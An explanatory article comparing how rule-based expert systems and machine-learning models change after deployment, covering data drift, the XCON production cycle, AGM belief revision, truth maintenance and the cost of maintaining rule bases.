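# Rule-based AI and machine learning after deployment: how each is updated, and what that means for safety

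## What can change in a deployed system, and who changes it

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to filter e-mail, diagnose faults and illnesses, spot fraud and match drivers with riders. Some work from rules that people wrote, and others from numbers that a computer adjusted to fit examples. After a system's release, new diseases appear, fraudsters find new tricks and companies change what they want. Whether the system changes too depends on what, if anything, can alter its knowledge.

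### Rules and weights

A symbolic system stores its knowledge as explicit statements or rules that people can read. Course notes from Oregon State University give the example "Cat(x) then Animal(x)", which means that if something is a cat, it is an animal. The if-then rules make up the rule base. A separate program, the inference engine, applies them to the facts of a case. Given that Tom is a cat, it concludes that Tom is an animal. The best-known symbolic systems are the expert systems that companies adopted in the 1980s. A medical expert system uses rules supplied by specialists to draw conclusions from a patient's symptoms.

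A trained model stores its knowledge as weights, the numbers that determine its outputs. Training adjusts those numbers until the outputs are close to the right answers in a set of examples. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which explain what falls under the European Union's AI Act, give the example of a spam filter. People label e-mails "spam" or "not spam", the training procedure finds patterns in the labelled e-mails, and the filter then sorts new messages.

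A toy version shows the arithmetic. Suppose the filter has one weight for each word, adds up the weights of the words in a message, and outputs 1 (spam) if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. Whenever it gets a training message wrong, the procedure corrects the weight of every word in that message:

new weight = old weight + step size × (right answer − filter's answer)

If the weight of "prize" starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1, letting through a spam message that contains the word raises the weight to 0.1. The filter catches most prize scams after thousands of such corrections, although nobody wrote a rule about prizes.

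Machine translation has used both methods. According to the Oregon State notes, bilingual experts wrote the translation rules by hand until the 1990s. Statistical systems then learned translations from paired texts. For example, if "apple" and "pingguo" often appear in matching English and Chinese sentences, they are probably translations of each other.

In reinforcement learning, a program, usually called an agent, tries actions and receives a reward, a number that measures how good the outcome was. No one supplies the right answers during training. The Commission's example is a robot arm that learns to grasp objects. The reward might be 1 when the arm holds the object and 0 when it drops it. The agent's policy is its mapping from situations to actions, here from what the arm's sensors register to its next movement. In most current systems, the weights of a neural network encode the policy,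 so changing the weights changes the policy.

Deployment is the period in which a system makes or informs real decisions. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), which argues that deployed reinforcement learning systems should never stop learning, uses the word for putting a trained policy to work in its intended environment. The word applies equally to a rule base, so the spam filter's deployment starts when it first filters a real inbox.

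### Facts, stored data, knowledge

Three quite different things can change inside a deployed system, and the everyday word "adapt" covers all of them.

The facts a deployed system works with change from case to case. A diagnostic program might be given a temperature of 39 °C for one patient and 37 °C for the next, and reach different conclusions using the same rules. Symbolic systems keep these facts in a working memory, a temporary store separate from the rule base. A trained model likewise applies the same weights to each new input.

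Stored notes and data persist from one case to the next. The Commission's guidelines mention a corporate assistant that answers questions about a set of documents. If the company replaces its old travel policy with a new one, the assistant will answer the same question differently, even though its weights haven't changed. Similarly, when somebody updates the price list that a rule-based ordering program looks up, the program's output changes while its rules stay the same.

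The rules or weights themselves can also change. A knowledge engineer, the person who turns an expert's knowledge into rules and maintains them, might raise a fever threshold from 38 °C to 38.5 °C. A developer might retrain the spam filter on this year's mail. Either change affects every later case that depends on it.

Outputs alone do not show which of the three has changed. The FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, defines a "locked model" in its glossary as one that gives the same output whenever it gets the same input, and whose parameters cannot be updated through use. The company assistant fits this definition only if its documents count as part of the input, along with the question. To find out what changed, one has to check the stores themselves.

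Chatbots are harder to classify. A large language model can pick up a new task from a few examples typed into the conversation, which is called in-context learning, and lose it when the conversation ends. Behdin and colleagues grant that this could in principle count as continual learning, with the text so far serving as part of the agent's changing internal state. They leave open whether a text window of finite length is enough for an agent that must explore and work out which of its actions earned the reward. In-context learning does not change the model's weights, so it belongs with the facts of the case, or with stored notes if the software saves the text for later.

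### Person, schedule or learning procedure

A person, a schedule, or the system's own learning procedure can start a change in the rules or weights. A knowledge engineer may edit a rule, or a developer may decide that the model is out of date and order retraining, which means producing a new version from newer data outside the running system. Retraining can also be scheduled. A bank might have its computers retrain a fraud model every Sunday night on the past month's transactions and install the result by Monday, with no one deciding anything that week. A learning procedure within the system may also alter rules or weights in response to what the system encounters while it runs.

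In the toy formula, the step size can by itself determine whether a learner ever stops changing. If it shrinks to zero, the weights settle permanently, even as new examples arrive, but if it stays above zero, every new mistake still moves them. Behdin and colleagues illustrate this with a network of 64 adjustable numbers. With a shrinking step size, the agent settles on one final setting, while with a step size that is itself learned and never reaches zero, it keeps adjusting.

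Some arrangements are hard to classify as either a schedule or a learning procedure. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) reviews programs that monitor a model for signs that its data have changed. In the general recipe, the program keeps a sliding window of recent cases, has the model predict each new one, and computes a warning statistic such as the error rate. When the statistic crosses a preset threshold, the program retrains the model on the recent cases and empties the window. This retraining happens without a human order or a set date, but it requires the right answers for the recent cases, which people have to supply in many settings. Other methods in the review skip detection and update the model with each incoming case or batch.

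Behdin and colleagues distinguish cases by who decides when the system retrains. Automatic retraining can count as genuine continual learning when it is part of the agent's own operation. When engineers outside the agent choose the moment, their limited knowledge limits when and how the policy changes. This test is workable, but the answer depends on where one draws the boundary of "the system". The bank's Sunday job is outside the boundary if the system is the fraud model, but inside it if the system is the whole installation.

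### How the world moves

Drift is a change, after release, in the cases a system meets or in the right answers to them. Write X for the input and y for the right answer. Khan and Sadaoui define drift as a difference between the joint probability P(X, y) at one time and at a later time. That joint probability is a product,

P(X, y) = P(X) × P(y | X),

where P(X) says how common each input is and P(y | X) how likely each answer is once the input is known. Either factor can move.

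When only P(X) changes, the system receives different inputs, but the relation between input and answer stays the same. In Khan and Sadaoui's example, a weather model trained on autumn data starts to receive winter data. It may do badly because its training data included few winter-like days.

When P(y | X) changes, the same input needs a different answer. *Neighborhood density estimation using space-partitioning based hashing schemes* (2025) gives the example of a reader whose interests change while the mix of news articles stays the same. A football article that was right to show in May is then wrong by September. *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* notes that a change of procedure in an emergency department can lead to different outcomes for patients who look just like earlier ones.

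A system's goals can change even when its environment does not. For example, a publisher that built its news recommender to collect clicks might now want readers to finish the articles. The readers and articles are the same, but the old click data doesn't measure whether readers finish. Behdin and colleagues list shifting priorities, new regulations and updated safety constraints among the sources of such change, and observe that it often comes from the designers or other stakeholders.

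Cases of a new kind are an extreme form of changed input, because P(X) for them was zero or close to zero in everything the builders worked from. For example, a filter that has only handled text may receive a message consisting of a picture of a QR code. *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* gives a medical example. New diagnosis codes came into use during the coronavirus pandemic, and prediction models trained on the earlier codes performed worse from 2020 onwards. The frequencies of the codes and the relations among them had both shifted, so a single event brought new kinds of case, different inputs and different right answers at the same time.

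Mixed drift is common enough that its two kinds of change are hard to label consistently. In a card fraud example, Khan and Sadaoui count holiday shopping as a change in the right answers and new fraud tactics as a change in the inputs. The opposite labels fit just as well, because holiday shopping changes the inputs, P(X), by adding unusual purchases, and a new fraud tactic can change the right answers, P(y | X), by making a once innocent pattern suspicious.

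Sources also use different terms for these changes. The FDA uses "data drift" only for changes in the inputs, many researchers reserve "concept drift" for changes in the correct answers, and Khan and Sadaoui use "concept drift" for both.

Drift can be sudden, as when the pandemic disrupted consumer behaviour. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) distinguishes two slower forms. In gradual drift, an old and a new pattern coexist for a while, and in incremental drift, a single pattern changes slightly at each step. Some drift recurs, as with seasonal spending. Behdin and colleagues point out that a system can also cause drift itself, since a recommender that keeps suggesting one sort of content may change what its users like.

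*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) measured how alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model changed when COVID-19 arrived. The model is a widely used program that flags patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Between the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, the share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The daily number of alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan's hospital paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

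Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, and many of the extra alerts may have been correct. They point out that hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which left sicker patients in the beds. The figures do show that the inputs changed enough to alter the system's effect on staff within weeks. In Michigan, people responded by switching the alerts off.

### Two questions inside one comparison

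Writers on AI often say that rule-based systems need manual updates, while machine learning adapts. *Medical AI across Data Regimes to Promote Proactive Health* describes expert systems as unable to learn from data and burdensome to maintain as medical knowledge evolves, because experts must work each new finding into the rules by hand. *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing* says that machine-learning algorithms, unlike expert systems, "continuously learn from new data and adapt over time".

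Data can change a trained model without anyone writing a new rule, which is a real difference from rule-based systems. But whether a system's knowledge consists of written symbols or learned numbers is a separate question from whether anything in the running system can change that knowledge. "Machine learning" describes how a model was made, and the model may not keep learning once it is deployed. In the Commission's spam filter example, the model learns during development. The AI Act's definition covers systems that "may" adapt after deployment, and the Commission's guidelines state that a system without that ability can still qualify as AI.

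The word "adapt" can also make rule-based systems sound more capable than they are. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Decision-Making*, a review of rule-based systems in medicine, describes the rule engine as "known for its ability to adapt to ever-changing situations". That is true if it means that a rule engine responds to each new set of facts, or that people can replace a rule without rebuilding the program. It is not evidence that the engine rewrites its own rules.

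Treating the questions separately yields four combinations, and real systems occupy all of them.

| | Fixed while in use | Self-updating while in use |
|---|---|---|
| **Hand-written rules** | XCON, which configured computer orders at Digital Equipment Corporation | Soar, a reasoning architecture that adds new rules from its own problem-solving |
| **Learned weights** | AlphaGo, the Go program that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | Lyft's ride-matching system of 2021, which updates its policy from the outcomes of its matches |

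The columns describe what the running system can change in itself. XCON's rules changed often over the years, but its maintainers made the changes. AlphaGo searched ahead from a new position at every move, but its developers had fixed its weights beforehand. The rows describe how the knowledge first got in, and Soar is in the upper row only because people write its starting rules. Cursor Tab, a code-completion service whose makers release newly trained versions throughout the day, is close to the line between the columns. Its placement again depends on whether "the system" includes the machinery that trains it.

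## How a rule-based system runs, and why running it leaves the rules unchanged

A rule-based system runs in a loop. The inference engine looks for rules whose conditions match the current facts, selects one, and carries out its action. The action changes the facts, so different rules may match on the next pass. Programmers call this loop the production cycle, because "production" is an older name for an if-then rule.

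XCON, Digital Equipment Corporation's configuration program, worked this way. Digital let customers combine components freely, so most orders were one of a kind. For each order, someone had to check that nothing was missing and decide where its 90 or so components went. In *The Formative Years* (1981), McDermott describes how he built the program, which he called R1, to do this job. He wrote it in OPS, a language with a rule memory, a working memory, and an interpreter that applies one matching rule per cycle. He describes the actions in OPS rules as modifying working memory.

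### Three rules and two boards

A toy version of McDermott's task has two cabinets and three rules:

- Default rule: IF a board is waiting, THEN put it in cabinet 1.
- B rule: IF a board is waiting and it is type B, THEN put it in cabinet 2.
- Fan rule: IF a board is in cabinet 2 and cabinet 2 has no fan, THEN add a fan to cabinet 2.

Putting a board in a cabinet deletes the fact that the board is waiting and adds its location. The engine takes boards in the order the customer listed them. An order now arrives for one type A board and one type B board.

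| Cycle | Rules that match | Rule applied | Working memory afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | Board 1 is type A and waiting. Board 2 is type B and waiting. Cabinet 2 has no fan. |
| 1 | Default rule (boards 1 and 2), B rule (board 2) | Default rule, to board 1 | Board 1 is type A and in cabinet 1. Board 2 is type B and waiting. Cabinet 2 has no fan. |
| 2 | Default rule and B rule (both for board 2) | B rule, to board 2 | Board 1 is type A and in cabinet 1. Board 2 is type B and in cabinet 2. Cabinet 2 has no fan. |
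| 3 | Fan rule | Fan rule | Board 1 is type A and in cabinet 1. Board 2 is type B and in cabinet 2. Cabinet 2 has a fan. |
| 4 | None | None, so the engine stops | No change |

In cycle 2, two rules apply to board 2. The default rule uses one fact, that the board is waiting, while the B rule also uses the board's type. When rules conflict like this, OPS chooses the one that uses the extra fact, on the assumption that its author wrote it for the special case. McDermott says that R1 relied heavily on this strategy, although which rule went first often made no difference.

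The fan rule matches in cycle 3 only because the B rule has just put a board in cabinet 2. The two rules are connected through working memory, although neither refers to the other. This is how a large rule base can produce long chains of steps.

R1's own rules were longer. One had eight conditions, including that R1 was placing boards of a certain family, that the next board was a particular kind of terminal interface, and that a suitable rack had enough free slots for it. Its action was to start checking whether there was panel space for the board. R1 recorded its current task as a fact in working memory, so even switching tasks was a change to the facts. A typical order took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible paths at each step.

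The toy program uses forward chaining, working from facts to conclusions. Backward chaining starts from a question. To find out whether cabinet 2 will need a fan, the engine searches for a rule that adds one and finds the fan rule. That rule requires a board in cabinet 2, so the engine searches for a rule that puts one there and finds the B rule. The B rule requires a waiting type B board, and the order contains one, so the answer is yes. If the order didn't give the board's type, the engine could prompt the user for it. The engine reads the rules in both methods but doesn't change them.

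### A board that no rule mentions

Suppose the manufacturer brings out a type C board, which is too tall for cabinet 1 and needs a new cabinet 3. When a customer orders one, the default rule matches, because its only condition is that a board is waiting, and the program assigns the board to cabinet 1. A technician discovers the mistake when trying to push the board in.

A more cautious author might have written the default rule as "IF a board is waiting and it is type A". No rule would then match the new board, so it would stay on the waiting list and the engine would stop.

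A gap of this kind is safer than a wrong placement if somebody looks at the waiting list. But the engine stops the same way whether it has finished an order or run out of matching rules. McDermott had expected R1 to need rules to test whether each subtask had reached its goal and rules to catch incorrect configurations, but it needed neither. When no rule for a subtask matched, he writes, "all that can be done has been done". This made R1 simpler for components the rules covered, but it also meant that, within a subtask, R1 never checked whether it had just put a component in the right place.

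DENDRAL, an early program that worked out the structure of organic molecules, had similar gaps. In its first version, a piece of code called WEIGHT returned 12 for carbon and handled several other common elements. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter by some of the program's builders, reports that they had to change the code whenever they encountered a new element or isotope. They later moved such facts into a table of properties, where adding an entry was trivial by comparison, though a person still had to do it.

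Rules that refer to properties can handle some new cases. If the default rule required the board to be no taller than the cabinet, it would reject the type C board as soon as someone entered the board's height. R1 used this approach in part, since it looked up how many slots a component needed in a database of component descriptions. A new model that differed only in the number of slots it needed could therefore have worked with the old rules. The approach fails when a new component differs in a way that no rule takes into account. For example, a board that fits but overheats its neighbours would pass all the height and slot checks.

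### A thousand failures later

Now let a thousand customers order a type C board, using the original default rule. Write R for the rule base, W₀ for the facts of an order at the start, and Wₜ for working memory after t cycles. The whole run is then repeated application of

Wₜ₊₁ = F(R, Wₜ),

where F is the inference engine. R appears only on the right-hand side. It helps determine each new state of working memory, and no equation gives it a new value. The output therefore depends on the rules and the starting facts, and the thousandth order goes wrong in the same way as the first.

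The production cycle has no error term like the one that corrected the spam filter's weights. When the technician discovers that the board doesn't fit, that information doesn't get back to the system.

Typing the discovery into the program doesn't help much. If the technician adds "board 3 does not fit in cabinet 1" to working memory, nothing happens, because no rule has that fact as a condition. A programmer could add a rule that sends any board that doesn't fit to a human for review. That would fix the current order, but the next order starts with a fresh working memory, so the default rule picks cabinet 1 again.

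The program could also save each failure in a file and use a rule to avoid any cabinet where the same type of board has failed before. Its behaviour would then improve with experience, although only its stored data would change. But a programmer has to foresee that boards may fail to fit and decide what counts as the same type, and the file would not help with the overheating board.

People found and reported R1's errors. Before Digital put the program into regular use, six experts checked its work on 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes. They reported faulty configuration knowledge to McDermott and faulty component descriptions to a Digital engineer, and both kinds of correction were manual.

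A rule-based system can change its own rules if its designers give it an action that writes to the rule base, as Soar's designers did. The designers then have to decide what the system should write when something goes wrong, and logic does little to determine the answer.

### Three statements that cannot all be true

Take a failure of the B rule. The rule rests on a general claim about B boards, and the failure brings that claim into conflict with two others:

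- Rule: every B board fits in cabinet 2.
- Label: board 7 is a B board.
- Observation: board 7 does not fit in cabinet 2.

Any two of these can be true together, but all three cannot. If the rule and the label are right, the observation is mistaken, perhaps because the technician held the board the wrong way round. If the rule and the observation are right, board 7 isn't a B board, and a clerk may have mistyped its code. If the label and the observation are right, the rule is false, perhaps because the manufacturer has moved a connector. All three arguments are valid, and deduction gives no reason to prefer one to another, because it only derives what follows from the premises.

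Deduction can't retract anything either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), an entry last revised in July 2026, writes Cn(A) for the set of everything that follows from a set of sentences A. One of the defining conditions on Cn is monotony:

if A ⊆ B, then Cn(A) ⊆ Cn(B).

In classical logic, adding premises never removes a conclusion. The rule and the label together imply that board 7 fits, and that conclusion remains even after we add the observation that it doesn't. A contradiction implies every sentence, so a program that kept deducing from there could prove anything, including false statements about cabinet 2. The toy engine would avoid this only because it matches patterns and never tests its facts for consistency.

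### Choosing what to give up

The theory of belief revision starts at this point. *On the logic of theory change* (1985), by Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, introduced its standard model, called AGM after their initials. Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier studied how legal codes change, a problem similar to maintaining a rule base.

AGM represents a person's or program's beliefs as a set K that already contains everything that follows from it. It defines three ways to change K. Expansion, K + p, adds a sentence p and all the consequences of adding it. Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other sentences that p no longer follows. Revision, K ∗ p, adds p and removes whatever would make the result inconsistent. Revision combines the other two, in a formula known as the Levi identity:

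K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p.

The formula removes the denial of the new sentence, then adds the new sentence. For board 7, that means giving up the conclusion that the board fits before adding the observation that it doesn't. A rational revision must satisfy six basic postulates.

| Postulate | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ p = Cn(K ∗ p) | The result contains all its own consequences. |
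| Success | p ∈ K ∗ p | The result contains the new sentence. |
| Inclusion | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p | The result contains nothing that simply adding p would not have produced. |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K ∗ p = K + p | If p contradicts nothing, revision just adds it. |
| Consistency | K ∗ p is consistent if p is | A coherent new sentence never leads to a contradiction. |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, then K ∗ p = K ∗ q | Wording makes no difference. |

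These postulates are based on a principle of minimal change. *Dynamics of Beliefs* explains that information is usually hard to obtain, so nobody should discard it without a serious reason, and new beliefs should stay as close as possible to the old ones.

The six postulates enforce that principle only weakly when p contradicts K, which is the case that matters here. The expansion K + p then contains every sentence in the language, so inclusion rules nothing out, and vacuity applies only when there is no conflict. The other four postulates require only that the result be consistent, contain p, contain its own consequences, and not depend on wording. A program that responded to board 7 by discarding everything except the observation would satisfy all six.

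AGM's contraction procedure uses a separate "selection function" to choose what to keep. The function picks the best of the largest parts of the old beliefs that do not imply the unwanted sentence, and the result is whatever the selected parts have in common. AGM applies this to complete sets of consequences, but it works the same way on a short list such as {rule, label}. If the unwanted sentence is "board 7 fits", the largest parts that do not imply it are {rule} and {label}. Selecting only one of them keeps that sentence and drops the other. Selecting both leaves nothing, because they have no sentence in common.

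According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the central theorem about this procedure for complete belief sets is that an operation satisfies the six basic postulates for contraction exactly when some selection function generates it. The postulates do not determine which function that is. If the function follows a transitive ranking of the alternatives, the contraction also satisfies two further postulates about giving up "p and q". A ranking is transitive if, whenever x ranks at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, x also ranks at least as high as z.

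Gärdenfors proposed a ranking of single sentences that he called epistemic entrenchment. More entrenched sentences are more useful for inquiry and decision, and the least entrenched are given up first. Logic limits the ranking, because a sentence can never be more entrenched than something it implies. For example, "every B board fits in cabinet 2" ranks no higher than "every B board made in May fits in cabinet 2". But logic doesn't determine how the rule about B boards ranks against "board 7 is a B board", because neither implies the other.

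Gärdenfors advised generally ranking laws of nature above single facts, because laws explain more. For board 7, this means keeping the rule and rejecting the label, which is sensible after one failure because clerks do mistype codes. But if the ranking stays the same and boards 8 and 9 don't fit either, the program concludes that they aren't B boards. After a thousand failures, it has recorded a thousand labelling errors and still has its original rule. AGM maps a set of beliefs and one new sentence to a new set of beliefs, but it has no procedure for changing the ranking along the way. Researchers still actively discuss how to model repeated changes.

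The success postulate also requires revision to accept every new sentence, so the program never gives up the technician's observation. Later models relax this. In semi-revision, the program adds the new sentence and then restores consistency by giving up either that sentence or some of the old ones. Makinson's screened revision (1997) protects a core of beliefs and rejects any new sentence that conflicts with them. A company might put its electrical safety limits in that core. Someone has to decide what belongs there, and new evidence can't correct a mistaken belief in the core.

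None of these operations produces a better rule. With the short list, everything the program can conclude after a change follows from the remaining sentences and the new one. If the program drops the B rule, it can conclude that at least one B board doesn't fit in cabinet 2, but not that boards made since May need cabinet 3, unless that already followed from its other sentences.

### What rests on what

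The disputed recovery postulate, the sixth basic postulate for contraction, shows why it matters how a system stores its beliefs. Recovery requires that removing a sentence and then adding it back restores every belief lost in the removal. That seems right for someone who briefly doubts that there is a dollar in her pocket, but it seems wrong in an example from the Stanford entry. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then finds out that the book is a novel and stops believing that Cleopatra had any child. Later a reliable source reports that Cleopatra did have a child. Recovery would require the reader to believe again that Cleopatra had both a son and a daughter, although her only source for that is the novel.

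Recovery can fail when the system stores a short list of basic beliefs, called a belief base, and derives everything else from it. This is closer to how a rule-based program stores its knowledge. Two bases can lead to the same conclusions and still change differently when new information arrives. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe believes that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and, separately, that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Bob believes that the party will support it and that Ms Smith will vote for it if and only if the party does. They agree about everything until they hear that the party will oppose the subsidy. Abe still expects her to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to.

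Truth maintenance systems track this kind of dependence inside a running program. They record the reasons for each conclusion and use those records to trace the consequences when something changes. Jon Doyle developed the first general one in a master's thesis at MIT and published the work in 1979. He later called the method "reason maintenance".

Suppose that the toy program records its placements with reasons:

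- "Board 2 goes in cabinet 2", because board 2 is type B (B rule).
- "Cabinet 2 needs a fan", because board 2 goes in cabinet 2 (fan rule).

The clerk now corrects the order, because board 2 is really type A. The truth maintenance system withdraws the statement that the board is type B. That statement was the only reason for the board's placement in cabinet 2, so the system withdraws the placement too, and with it the fan. The fan would stay if another B board were also in cabinet 2, because it would have a second reason. The default rule can now place board 2 in cabinet 1, and all three rules are the same as before. This improves on the basic production cycle, where an old conclusion stays in working memory until a rule deletes it.

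The standard design firmly separates rules from facts. McAllester's survey *Truth Maintenance* (1990) describes a typical system with four operations. One adds a general constraint, such as "if the spark plug is sparking, then the rotor is turning". Another checks whether a statement follows from the constraints and a set of observations about a particular car. The last two return the statements and the constraints that support an answer, and none of the four removes a constraint.

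If a mechanic reports that the plug is sparking and the rotor isn't turning, the system detects a contradiction and traces it back to its sources. In McAllester's account, the contradiction can then be "blamed" on some of the observations. The trace also lists the constraint involved, so the mechanic could suspect the general rule, but the interface gives no way to act on that suspicion.

Some systems also accept rules with exceptions, of the form "if P, then assume Q unless there is evidence to the contrary". Writing the B rule this way avoids the contradiction over board 7, because the technician's report blocks the conclusion that the board fits. But each report affects only the board it describes, so when board 8 arrives without one, the program again assumes that it will fit, however many earlier boards have failed.

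A programmer can work around the fixed constraints by making the rule's reliability an assumption. The constraint becomes "if the B rule is sound and this is a B board, then it fits in cabinet 2", so the system can trace a contradiction back to the assumption that the B rule is sound. De Kleer's (1986) assumption-based system suits this well because it finds the smallest sets of assumptions behind each conclusion. McAllester notes its use in fault diagnosis, where engineers want to explain what they see with as few faults as possible. In the worst case, the time and memory de Kleer's system needs grow exponentially.

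Preferring the explanation with the fewest faults eventually leads to the opposite conclusion from entrenchment. After one failure, a bad rule and a bad label each explain the evidence with a single fault. After a thousand, the choice is between one bad rule and a thousand bad labels, so the preference for fewer faults favours giving up the rule. That looks like the better answer for the factory, provided the program keeps its failures on file from one order to the next. But the preference for fewer faults is also an ordering that people chose, and it can go wrong. A printer that stamped the wrong code on a thousand boards would also be a single fault, and the program can consider that explanation only if somebody has listed it as a possibility.

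Identifying the faulty rule is not enough to fix the system. If the program drops the B rule, B boards still match the default rule, which sends them to cabinet 1, where they may not fit either. The factory needs a new rule, such as "B boards made since May go in cabinet 3", which a person has to write or a program has to work out from examples.

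## How people revise a rule base, and what it costs

A rule that sends B boards made since May to cabinet 3 is one line of text, but adding it safely to a program that a factory depends on takes much longer than writing it. Somebody has to notice the error, an expert has to explain the right answer, a knowledge engineer has to edit the rules, the team has to rerun old orders, and the new version has to reach users.

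### One rule from report to release

The rule change starts with the technician who can't fit board 7 into cabinet 2. If she moves the board by hand and tells nobody, the rules stay the same and the program repeats the mistake. Some errors cause no visible problem during assembly, so nobody has anything to report. A board that fits but overheats may fail in the customer's office a year later, and few people would trace the fault back to a cabinet assignment.

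Next, an expert explains that the manufacturer moved a connector in May. That accounts for board 7, but the rule also has to cover boards nobody has seen yet. The expert may not know whether every plant made the change in the same month. Experts are often better at spotting a wrong answer than at stating the rule behind the right one. KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, an online history of XCON, reports that the program's experts did not always think of exceptional cases when asked, but recognised them when they saw a flawed configuration.

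The knowledge engineer then writes the rule:

- New rule: IF a board is waiting, it is type B and it was made since May, THEN put it in cabinet 3.

OPS will prefer the new rule to the B rule because the new rule uses an extra fact, the board's date of manufacture. But if customers' orders don't give that date, the rule will never match until someone adds it to the facts of each order. Cabinet 3 also has no fan, and the fan rule covers only cabinet 2 because its author assumed that B boards would go there. The boards that the new rule puts in cabinet 3 will therefore overheat, even though the rule does what the expert asked for.

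Rerunning old orders catches some mistakes of this kind. The engineer runs a file of past orders through the old and new versions and checks every difference. Orders with newer B boards should come out differently, so someone has to judge whether each difference is a fix or a new mistake. The missing fan is easy to overlook because the file contains no approved layout with a B board in cabinet 3. To catch it, an expert would have to read the new layouts. In the 50-order check before R1 went into regular use, the experts spent one to two hours on each order, according to KubeDojo. At that rate, checking 50 orders takes 50 to 100 hours, even if only one expert reads each order.

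People keep using a faulty rule base until a corrected version is released. *Maintenance of KBS's by Domain Experts* (Bultman, Kuipers and van Harmelen, 2000) describes this delay in ISB, a Dutch program that 28 offices used to sort employers into 55 sectors for social insurance. An expert explained each change to the knowledge engineers, who implemented it and returned it for the expert to check. The expert could then ask for more changes, and the offices got a new version only after this exchange had finished.

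### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

The factory expert who knows about connectors can't write OPS rules, so a knowledge engineer has to learn enough about connectors to ask sensible questions and then write the rules. The two have to talk through everything that goes into the program, and a faster computer doesn't speed that up. AI researchers called this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, and *Representation in Knowledge Based Systems* (1985) lists it among the most important problems in the field.

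ISB had more than 1,500 rules in about 250 modules, and relied on two knowledge engineers to deal with several dozen update requests a year. Users kept reporting bugs, and employers kept taking up activities that lawmakers had not foreseen, such as publishing CD-ROMs. Bultman and colleagues report that many programmers had worked on ISB, each in a different style, until the original design was hardly recognisable. Earlier changes had made later ones harder, because an engineer had to work out what the existing rules did before changing them.

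The team's remedy was an editor that lets the expert make some changes directly. The expert draws a tree of questions and answers, and the editor translates it into ISB's rules. After a five-minute explanation, an expert who had no IT background and had not helped design the editor used it to build several of the requested changes. That is encouraging, but it was an informal trial with one person. The editor won't save a tree with a missing conclusion, but it can't check whether a conclusion is right. Before building the editor, the team also had to reconstruct a model of what ISB did, with an expert's help.

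### XCON: half the rules every year

Digital had the same bottleneck on a much larger scale. Before XCON, its technical editors checked customers' orders by hand and could not keep up. Polit, a Digital employee, says in *R1 And Beyond* that many attempts to automate the job had failed. Carnegie Mellon University, where McDermott worked, delivered the first version of XCON in 1980, with about 750 rules.

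Digital had to put together a group to maintain the university's program. Most of the group were engineers with no expertise in AI, and none of them knew the language McDermott had used. They needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon to take over. When Digital adopted a second program, XSEL, which helped sales staff put orders together, the XCON group had no time to maintain it, so the company had to train more people. It eventually set up a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship, so training a new maintainer took about a year.

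XCON kept growing. By November 1983 it had about 3,300 rules, according to KubeDojo, which cites a retrospective by two people who worked on the program. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) report in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that it had 6,200 rules after seven years, and that about 50% of them changed every year. That is roughly 3,100 rules a year, or 12 every working day. Some changes may have corrected a single number and others replaced a rule's whole logic, so the count is only a rough guide to the work.

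Most of this change probably came from Digital's products. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, describe a program that did a similar job for telephone equipment at AT&T. They stored product knowledge differently, partly to avoid XCON's troubles, and their method caught many inconsistencies before the program ran. Yet some AT&T products changed almost as fast as Digital's, and the engineers had no control over when they changed. A better design makes each change less work, but engineers still have to update the program when the company launches new products.

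### Why one edit disturbed another

Soloway and colleagues write that XCON performed satisfactorily but was becoming more and more difficult to change. This was partly because of its size and partly because OPS gave programmers no direct way to specify that one job should come before another. If the order mattered, they had to build it into the rules' conditions.

XCON's programmers controlled the order in which rules applied mainly through contexts, the facts that recorded the current task. Neumann (1988), in *Configuration Expert Systems*, reports that contexts put the subtasks in a definite order and that XCON rarely had to undo a step. But over the years the programmers also controlled rule order with various tricks that made the code hard to follow.

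For example, suppose one rule checks the voltage of a waiting B board and another puts the board in a cabinet. Both have the same conditions, and the programmer wants the check to come first. She adds a condition to the checking rule that is always true, such as "the order has a customer number". OPS selects the rule that uses the extra fact, so the check now comes first. Three years later, another programmer sees that customer numbers have nothing to do with voltage and deletes the condition. Boards start going into cabinets unchecked, although nobody has changed either rule's action.

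Rules that served several situations caused a different difficulty, because a maintainer who wanted to change one for a single situation could not be sure what else it was for. Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, trace the problem to rules whose functions nobody had clearly specified, and call XCON's maintenance a "nightmare". They were proposing their own solution, so they had some reason to overstate the problem, but Digital's decision to write a new language also suggests that it was serious.

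### What RIME changed

Digital began rewriting XCON in the new language, RIME. RIME lets programmers assign rules to a "problem space" for one subtask, so a maintainer can see which rules belong to that subtask. Programmers can also attach a standard method to the space. In Neumann's simplified description, one common method has four steps: propose possible actions, eliminate the unsuitable ones, apply what remains, and evaluate the result, either trying again or leaving the subtask. Templates restrict the forms that rules may take, which discourages programmers from using tricks of their own.

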